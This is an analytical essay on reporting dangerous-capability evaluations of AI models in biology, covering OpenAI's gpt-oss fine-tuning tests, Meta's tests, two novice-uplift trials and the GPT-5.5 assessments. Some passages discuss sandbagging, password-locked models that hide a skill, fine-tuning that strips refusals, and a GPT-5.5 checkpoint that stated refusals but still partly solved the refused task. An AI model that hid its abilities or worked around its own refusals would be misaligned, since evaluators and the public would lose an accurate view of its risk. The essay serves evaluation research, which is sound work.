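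The Gemini report compares the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published work, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts. However, on the virology test the experts had answered in a harder format than the model, so the added scores make Gemini look somewhat better than a fair comparison would.

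### A tie that depended on the answer format

OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%. From these scores, a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

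SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct statement. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. They suggest the models may have tied in the easier format because both had reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

The harder format can turn a small difference in knowledge into a larger difference in score. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one independently and gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get 35% of the questions right, because 0.81^5 = 0.35. A model that judges 85% correctly will get 44%, so a four-point difference on single statements becomes a nine-point difference in score. In the single-answer format, a model can often find the right option by ruling out a few wrong ones, so extra knowledge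 about the remaining options may add nothing to its score.

The format may not explain the whole change. OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. The change could also be due to chance, which is more plausible if the test had few questions. At the usual 95% level, a gap of nine points would be well within the range of chance on a test of 100 questions, and just outside it on a test of 300. STREAM requires developers to state the number of questions and the statistical uncertainty of the scores, but OpenAI gave no uncertainty for this test.

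OpenAI did disclose that it had used the single-answer format for the virology test. It could hardly have discussed the departure from SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio had not yet published it. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI clearly explained its change of format. The important fact about the virology test was therefore public, but readers could not have known what the format concealed until somebody ran the test in another way.

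### What a fuller checklist can and cannot provide

The guides overlap less than one might expect on the details that bear on sensitivity:

| Detail | Forum's tiers | STREAM, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' expertise | Public | Required for graders and for people whose scores serve as a comparison, but not for the team that elicits the model's answers |
| Hours of elicitation | May be public, as an estimate | Suggested as a measure of attempts to get around safeguards, otherwise optional |
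| Model version | Public, unless it would expose a serious weakness | Required |
| Active safeguards | No separate entry, but the public findings include risk levels with and without safeguards | Required |
| Tools, harness and fine-tuning | Trusted networks, with general principles possibly public | Required, with attestation for sensitive parts |
| Test questions | One example public, without hazardous details; private sets stay private | One example required, with sensitive parts removed |

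Oddly, the Forum offers the number of hours spent on elicitation as a substitute for details of the work, while a developer can earn full credit for STREAM's criterion 3.iii without reporting hours at all. The model answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for that criterion does report six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, or roughly 1,900 hours, which would help a reader considerably. But a developer that spent a single afternoon on elicitation could satisfy the same criterion by describing that work in enough detail.

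McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test. A badly flawed test can earn full marks if the report describes its flaws, so a high score is no evidence that a model is safe. STREAM also weights every criterion equally, although the elicitation details are much more useful to a reader of a null result than, say, the number of days the safety team had to consider the findings.

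Still, some of the required details do more than reveal omissions. The number of refusals, for example, is harmless to publish, and that one number can show readers that a low score doesn't rule out a dangerous ability. Suppose that a test has 50 questions, and the developer has said that a score below 60% would rule out the ability. The model refuses 20 questions and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 48% and appears to lack the ability. But it was right on 80% of the questions it answered. Had it answered all 50, it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 88%, so the test has not ruled out the ability.

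Results under several conditions are even more useful. Under STREAM's criterion 4.iii, developers should report whether they repeated the test with major changes, such as different safeguards or tools, and how the results compared. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and the best of five attempts. Only the last score exceeds a threshold of 60%, like the one in the paper's example of a laboratory test. If the developer published only the 47.3%, the score would be accurate, but readers would wrongly conclude that the model could not reach the threshold.

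The pattern across conditions also gives some indication of sensitivity. In this example the score was still rising when the testers stopped, so a further improvement might have raised it again. If the three scores had been 47%, 48% and 48%, the reader would have some reason to think the testers had come close to the model's best performance. Even then, the testers might have missed a better technique, or the model might have been sandbagging throughout.

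Best-of-five scoring also complicates the comparison, because testers use an answer key to pick the best of five answers and an attacker would not have one. Some of the rise to 63.7% may reflect this advantage. To tell how much, a reader would need single-attempt results under the same conditions, which this example does not include.

Neither guide asks developers to measure sensitivity directly. A developer could do so by training a model to hide a harmless laboratory skill unless the prompt contains a password, then giving the model to the elicitation team without the password to see whether the team uncovers the skill. Repeating this with several models and skills would give a detection rate that the developer could publish without any hazardous content. The rate would apply only to abilities hidden in that way, and a team might do worse with a dangerous skill that nobody had planted.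 But it would give readers an estimate of s, which they cannot get from even a complete list of prompts and tools.

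## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests before it released gpt-oss in 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train it further. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model, called gpt-oss below, as dangerous as it could in biology. It concluded that the model still fell short of the danger level it calls High, and it published an unusually full account of the attempt.

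Fine-tuning matters more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the developer's servers. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban users and add safeguards if it finds a problem after release. It can't do any of this once people have copied a model to their own computers, where they can also train away its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, points out that developers of recent open models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would remove those refusals first, and people have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models.

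A null result for an open model also has to remain valid after release, because OpenAI cannot recall the model if somebody later finds a better way to bring out its abilities.

### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect biological data and a large computing budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods.

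OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They report that this can be done without lowering its scores on general benchmarks, which addresses the concern that removing refusals also weakens a model. They then trained it to make better use of a web browser and gave it expert-level biology material. Some of that material focused on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model had trailed human experts most in early experiments. The researchers described the training only in outline and kept the retrained model private to avoid giving attackers a method. They also disclosed that they had used a near-final checkpoint with abilities similar to the released model's.

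OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Skill | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge across the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the lower figure, below the higher |
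| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a stricter baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The released version scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. If OpenAI had tested only that version, it could have correctly reported a null result for a model that beats the experts after retraining.

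SecureBio supplied four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same on these as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model, with browsing.

### How OpenAI concluded that the model was below High

OpenAI tracks severe risks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, that enables them to create known biological threats. None of the eight tests measures this directly, since none involved novices. Wallace and colleagues call most of their tests harmless stand-ins for key steps and leave the final verdict to a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the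 evidence and decided that gpt-oss had not reached High.

Much of OpenAI's argument depends on comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. The comparison was cautious because the version of o3 tested had been trained not to refuse but had not received the extra biology training given to gpt-oss. However, the judgment about o3 was itself a null result. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI had been treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High since July. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it may be wrong about gpt-oss for the same reason.

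The verdict also depends heavily on a single skill, troubleshooting laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later, were the two tests on which the models clearly trailed the experts, and both require much the same ability to find what went wrong in a procedure. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a safety signal no other test provided. That is probably right, but it means that the case for "below High" would have been much weaker without a test whose realism a reviewer doubted.

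TroubleshootingBench is also small. OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 questions, one for each protocol. On a set of that size, a model as good as the 36.4% baseline would score between about 23% and 50% roughly 95% of the time. The baselines also need careful interpretation, because Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus score.

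OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune any of them. This makes the other models look weaker than they are, so a result showing that one of them matches gpt-oss is fairly reliable, but a lead for gpt-oss may only reflect the extra work OpenAI had put into it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and only OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them. SecureBio, which also did its own red-teaming, compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model.

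Wallace and colleagues warn about relying on such comparisons. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last open one, open models can pass the High threshold in small steps without any single release appearing to be the cause.

### What the outside reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and the harness, and one hour to question its researchers. The results in the draft came from applying the method to an older model, o4-mini, so the reviewers were judging the plan for gpt-oss before OpenAI had carried it out.

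METR describes its remit as intentionally narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations on elicitation or additional tests that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That would have excluded a long effort to collect better biology data. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Within these limits, the review improved the test. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response, OpenAI added the training material on protocol errors, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and published results for a version changed only so that it no longer refused requests, which let readers distinguish refusal from inability. OpenAI also corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated the models' performance, and the scores fell when it ran all the models again.

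METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, saying that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR disagrees, saying that OpenAI published neither clear criteria nor a justification for them, and that when METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registered thresholds are set before the results are seen, which would be reassuring, but OpenAI did not tell METR what its thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

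This disagreement may explain why the two organisations count differently. According to METR's table, OpenAI acted on eight of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR says that OpenAI counted nine. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's, because they would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or counted urgency differently. The one unresolved request about thresholds is more informative than any of the totals.

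METR wrote its post under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve it. METR says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the criteria for High. Because METR disclosed the edit, readers at least know where something is missing. The post comes close to the attestation that STREAM recommends for sensitive elicitation details, and it is more credible because METR reported what OpenAI did not do.

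### What the disclosures leave open

OpenAI's most useful disclosure for interpreting its null result is the model's near-zero refusal rate, because it rules out refusals, the most common reason for a misleadingly low score. The second most useful is that OpenAI trained the model on its weakest skill, where finding ability would have most affected the verdict. The model still did worse than the experts after that training.

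Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with a seven-figure budget but do not report what OpenAI spent on its own training run, and OpenAI leaves cost estimates for later. The attacker's budget could be anything from $1 million to almost $10 million. The original training of gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. An attacker near the top of the range could buy more computing than that training used. If OpenAI spent only a small fraction of such a budget, it tested a much poorer attacker than the one it described.

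The quality of the training data is harder for outsiders to judge. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. They also report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which implies that the specialist material contributed less. The model may have had little left to learn, or the material may have been too thin to teach it much. Better data would probably help an attacker more if the second explanation is right, but the published results do not settle which one is.

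OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological documents from the model's original training data and roughly halved the share of some other biology material. The researchers found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction, so restoring that material might not quickly help an attacker. But they did not train the model on the removed documents, and they acknowledge that doing so might add more than their method did.

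OpenAI also used simple harnesses, although more elaborate ones have raised scores in other work. In biology, it had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve results. A reviewer urged OpenAI to apply a stronger technique, choosing the best of several attempts, to every test. OpenAI declined because it expected little gain. It should have tested that expectation, given how much a new harness had raised a model's score in Project Naptime.

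The attacker OpenAI imagined does not cover an ordinary case that METR describes, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own research and then releases the new weights. The start-up might intend no harm, but a novice could download the retrained model. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider actors with more resources than the attacker it imagined.

### Steven Adler's criticism

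A few months before the gpt-oss tests, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that developers should test task-specific versions of their models, trained to show how far a model can go in a dangerous field such as designing new biological weapons. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that its public reports gave limited evidence that it was keeping the commitment.

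On its own, the phrase "custom fine-tuning" in a system card could mean training that only removes refusals or training that also adds skill in biology. Adler distinguished between the two, and only the second would have met Adler's standard. A commenter who had worked on early tests of this kind in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist on release day, because people keep building better harnesses for it. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either.

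OpenAI then changed the commitment. Adler was happy overall to see the framework updated in April 2025, but he objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* quotes him as saying that dropping a commitment is better than keeping it and not following it, but that OpenAI should be clearer about having backed off. In response to questions about the testing of another model, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI spokesperson referred CyberScoop to the framework, which applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new danger threshold. OpenAI does not seem to have replied to Adler directly.

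The gpt-oss paper is the best evidence that OpenAI is willing to run fine-tuning tests. It does not show that OpenAI had run them on earlier models or would run them on later closed ones. Tests of closed models more often use a helpful-only variant that has not been trained for a particular danger.

### Meta's tests without fine-tuning

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a lighter test of another open-weight model, built for writing and reasoning about code. The report is dated 11 May 2026, but it cites web pages that Meta consulted in September 2025 and compares the model only with others from 2025. Meta concluded that the Code World Model was no more dangerous than the open models people could already download.

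Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said that it intended to explore fine-tuning in future. The assumption is weak for open weights, because one expert can retrain a model and post it for novices to download. Refusals cannot explain the low scores, since Meta recorded none from its own model on any of the text-only biology tests. But Meta did not measure how much biology the model could learn from further training.

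Meta also limited the use of tools, giving them to the models on only two biology tasks, finding answers in scientific papers and working with genetic sequences, and allowing five uses per question. On the literature task, tools raised the models' scores from below those of the human experts to above them. Meta did not test tools on its own questions about high-risk biological work, where a similar improvement would have mattered more.

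Meta describes its repeated runs better than OpenAI does. It repeated each text-only biology test until it had asked the model at least 625 questions, counting repeats, so it ran a 100-question test seven times. It reported the average score, with an uncertainty that accounts for both the limited number of questions and the variation between answers. Meta ran the tests with tools only once. With a single run, the score on the 199 literature questions is uncertain by up to seven points in either direction.

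Meta used gpt-oss as one of its comparison models. OpenAI had defended releasing gpt-oss by pointing to the open models available at the time, and gpt-oss then became part of the standard that a later release had to meet. On the text-only questions of SecureBio's virology test, Meta measured 40.7% for gpt-oss and 23.8% for its own model, a gap of about 17 points. Human experts had averaged 22%, but on the original version of the test, which uses images. On Meta's own test of protocols for low-risk stand-ins for dangerous organisms, its model trailed the best model by only seven points.

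### How far elicitation moves a score

Whether fine-tuning or better tools could close gaps of that size is an empirical question, and the published measurements give very different answers for different tasks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with several settings for how long it reasons before answering, with and without tools. These are general benchmarks, but the model is the same throughout:

| Benchmark | Short reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning, no tools | Long reasoning, with tools |
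|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

Longer reasoning and tools nearly quadrupled the score on the hardest questions. On graduate-level science questions, almost all the gain came from longer reasoning, and tools added less than a point. A reader therefore cannot correct a weakly elicited score by adding a fixed amount, and has to know which conditions the testers used.

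Rewording the instructions usually has a smaller effect. Meta tried six versions of the general instructions on four biology tests, and the gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 3.5 to 5.1 points. Some of that gap is probably chance. With about 700 answers to the virology questions, the best and worst of six equally good versions could score about four points apart by chance alone. But short instructions, or none, did well on all four tests, which suggests a real effect. The elaborate instructions, including one that told the model to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts, did no better.

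Repeated attempts can matter more, at least where success is easy to recognise. Wallace and colleagues found that none of three other elicitation methods would bring gpt-oss up to o3's level on professional-level hacking challenges, but they estimated that it would solve 75% of the challenges with 367 attempts at each. A hacker testing those attempts on a private copy of the software can see at once which one worked. Someone with 367 answers to a laboratory problem would have to test them in the lab, so repeated attempts help much less in biology unless the attacker has the expertise to recognise the right answer.

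## Two 2026 studies of novices that reached different results

None of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss involved novices, the people its High threshold is about. Two teams published studies of novices in February 2026, both using models from mid-2025. One found no significant benefit from AI, and the other found a large one. Both teams published their results in full, so readers can check how much they could have learned from the verdicts and testing conditions alone.

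### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. A computer program then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

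The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. Three core tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers had already set up the laboratory and bought the supplies, and nobody had to carry one product through all three tasks, so completing them all would not have shown that a novice could manage such a project alone.

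The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group produced them. The team disclosed that it lowered the standard for virus production after the trial, but before learning who belonged to which group. It also disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped pay for the work.

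### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial's result is weak evidence against AI having doubled a participant's odds of success. If it had, we would expect about six of the nine people who succeeded to come from the AI group, but four or fewer would come from it by chance in about one such trial in seven. If AI made no difference, four or fewer would come from it about half the time.

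The difference between the groups also had to be large to be statistically significant. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13. Even if AI had helped and the AI group had reached ten, Hong and colleagues would have had to report no significant difference.

The researchers had planned for many more successes, about 14 in the internet group and 31 in the AI group, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was only 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling. By Bayes' theorem, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a reader who was 20% sure that AI doubled the odds, and otherwise expected no effect, should still be 14.4% sure after learning only that there was "no significant difference".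 Knowing the actual counts would lower that to 9.5%, because four successes with AI against five with the internet is a worse result for AI than many others that would also have been reported as not significant.

After the trial, the team pooled the results of the three core tasks and two others, using a statistical model that assumes AI's effects on different tasks are related. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, their estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was below 1. The estimate was higher because it also reflected tasks where the AI group did better, such as growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the results is reasonable if AI helps with the tasks in similar ways, but an analysis chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than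 the registered one.

The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who reached a late step in a task also counted as a success at the earlier ones.

### Up to 13 hours at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten, from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, answered the questions for six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, typically one each, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

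Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times. This is a large improvement, but the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), is actually a ratio of odds.

The questions were also hard for experts, who scored 22.2% without AI on SecureBio's virology test. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, but they had an advantage because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30.

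AI did not improve performance on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because they had given both groups the key scientific paper.

### Models that did better without their users

On most of the benchmarks that allowed a comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices with AI help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%, so a novice who copied the model's answers could have expected to score almost twice as high. The researchers had done little to draw out the model's ability, giving it each question without worked examples.

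The gap arose partly because the novices did not know which model was best. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, almost exactly the average for the models alone. How they used the models also mattered. Most tried to check the answers, about half expressed doubt about which model to believe, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Someone who knows little biology may reject a right answer when checking it.

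Novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think conversation with a model may be especially useful on open-ended questions. The result is weak evidence for that view because the study used only 18 questions and a few participants had found them online.

The laboratory participants also seem not to have used everything the models could do. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have helped them interpret pictures of their cells. In the DNA task, models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues did not report how the models alone would have answered the same questions, so it is unclear how much better an expert user would have done.

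Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory study, points out in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. Clumsy use is a proper part of a trial that tests whether an average novice would have benefited in mid-2025, but it makes the trial less sensitive if the question is whether the model could help a novice who learned to use it well. Other people may also build tools that make a model easier to use, which Righetti says could take months. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst case.

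### Which differences could explain the results

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If AI had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, the AI group would have had four or fewer of the nine successes only about 2% of the time. The testing conditions differed in several ways:

| Condition | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hands-on laboratory work | Questions and programming tasks on a computer |
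| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| AI training | Four hours for everyone | None described, but some participants had experience of testing or prompting models |
| Models | Leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same generation, from the same companies |
| Safeguards | Content filters off; no statement about trained refusals | Safeguards on |
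| Tools | Internet and ordinary chat interfaces, with image uploads | Internet, an interface to several models, and a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports |
| Main measure | Completion of all three core tasks | Accuracy across many separate questions and tasks |

The models in the two studies were too similar to explain much of the difference in results. Safeguards can't explain it either, since the study with the content filters off found the smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This doesn't establish that they had no difficulty, because the researchers inferred it mainly from written reflections, and the instructions for these did not ask about refusals. It is also unclear whom the figure covers, because the percentages reported for the AI condition correspond to whole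 numbers out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants. The researchers may have counted some people more than once.

A more plausible explanation is that one study tested physical tasks and the other written ones. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. But the laboratory results only partly fit this explanation, because AI seemed to help with growing cells, which takes manual skill, and not with completing the DNA task, much of which involved choosing the right sequences on a computer. In the computer study, the largest gain came on a programming task about gene fragments, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. The participants in that task could program, which may have helped them use the models' answers.

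Skill with AI may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' study included expert red-teamers, and the ten people who answered its questions practiced repeatedly over two months. However, the laboratory participants had more hours to learn, and those who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use.

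The studies also differed in their main measure. In the laboratory study, participants who completed only two of the three core tasks counted as failures, while participants in the computer study received credit for each question. AI could therefore have helped with many single steps in both studies but changed only the computer study's result.

The two papers cannot separate these explanations, because the studies differed in task, users, tools, scoring and design. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, calls both studies randomised controlled trials. That is true of the laboratory study, but in the computer study the ten people who answered most of the questions alternated between conditions in a fixed order. A laboratory trial with a third group that could consult an experienced AI user would show how much the participants' own skill at using AI had limited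 them.

### What the verdicts alone would have told a reader

If Hong and colleagues had published only their process and the finding of "no significant difference", and withheld the rest of their results, a reader would have seen random assignment, independent judging, leading models without content filters and a planned sensitivity of 90%. The hours would have looked even more impressive, since participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. That is about 150 times the figure Anthropic gave in 2023.

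Most readers would have overestimated the value of this null result. The trial was planned to have a 90% chance of detecting roughly a tripling of the odds. A reader who was 20% sure of an effect that large, and relied on the plan, would have lowered that estimate to 2.6%. The team later calculated that the chance of detection was 73%, which should have lowered the estimate only to 6.6%. Readers also needed the internet group's success rate, which is harmless to publish and would have shown that the tasks were too hard for the trial to detect a moderate benefit reliably. Anthropic's small pilot in 2024 had the opposite problem, because nearly everyone succeeded.

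Experts in the subject and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction, overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help. They expected success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, or about nine and 21 people respectively. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk came notably closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. It is hard to say how much of that change was due to the results.

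The dates and names of the models would have helped readers more than the hours. According to METR's post, companies launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, and they usually release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. So a company that cites a trial this long when it releases a model will almost always be citing evidence about an older model. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies can run on every model.

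The computer study's verdict would have misled readers in the other direction. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from two universities, published a summary that is close to a verdict with a process disclosure. It explains who took part, what the two groups could use and how long they had, and states that the study involved no laboratory work. A reader could correctly conclude that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, and that this may not carry over to the laboratory. But it omits that overall accuracy with AI was only about 17%, and that the experts had less time. Without these facts, "exceeded domain experts" sounds like a stronger result than it was.

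If the novices in the computer study had gained nothing from AI, the most useful detail to disclose would have been how the models scored on their own. If the models had scored high alone and the novices had scored low with their help, this would have shown that the novices had limited the results, and that the same models might be much more dangerous when used by more skilled people.

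## Three verdicts on GPT-5.5 in April 2026

Readers could check the verdicts in the two novice studies against full results, but they could only partly check the verdicts on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Before the release, OpenAI, SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, all examined the model's biological abilities. SecureBio published a long report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains OpenAI's own scores, a summary of SecureBio's findings, and CAISI's one-sentence verdict.

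OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, as it had GPT-5.4, and nobody claimed the model was harmless. The open questions were how far it had advanced beyond earlier models and whether it was nearing Critical, the level above High. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a Critical model as one that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

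### SecureBio's week with the model

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI had switched off its content filters, but the checkpoints kept their trained refusals. SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four sets of questions at a very high reasoning setting, and ran each set at least ten times:

| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 52.0% | None |
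| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory techniques | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model refused too few questions for refusals to have hidden much of its ability on these tests. It outscored every expert who had taken them, except one who had answered only two questions on World-Class Bio. Experts often answer only some of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded for any model.

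SecureBio gives margins of 0.6 points or less for these scores. Margins that small can only reflect variation between runs. Replacing the questions with similar ones could move the score by up to about five points in either direction on the 322-question virology test, and by up to about ten points on the 96-question World-Class Bio.

Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret because SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores leave out the questions a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and did better than GPT-5.5 on the remainder. The questions a model agrees to answer are probably less hazardous and may also be easier, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

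SecureBio also tested the later checkpoint as an agent, in a standard harness that let it run code and use specialised biology software. The checkpoint beat the median expert on ABC-Bench, whose three tasks include designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, but it set no records. It refused so often on ABLE, which covers nine steps of a protein-design project, that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining runs.

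The model sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative, and then worked on the alternative in a way that partly or fully solved the original. On one ABLE task it stated a refusal in every run, yet many runs still produced a plan that met many of the original criteria. Testers who discard every run with a refusal would have no results for that task, while scoring those runs as zero would understate the model's ability. SecureBio avoided both mistakes on ABLE by reporting the raw scores, the corrected scores and the refusal rates.

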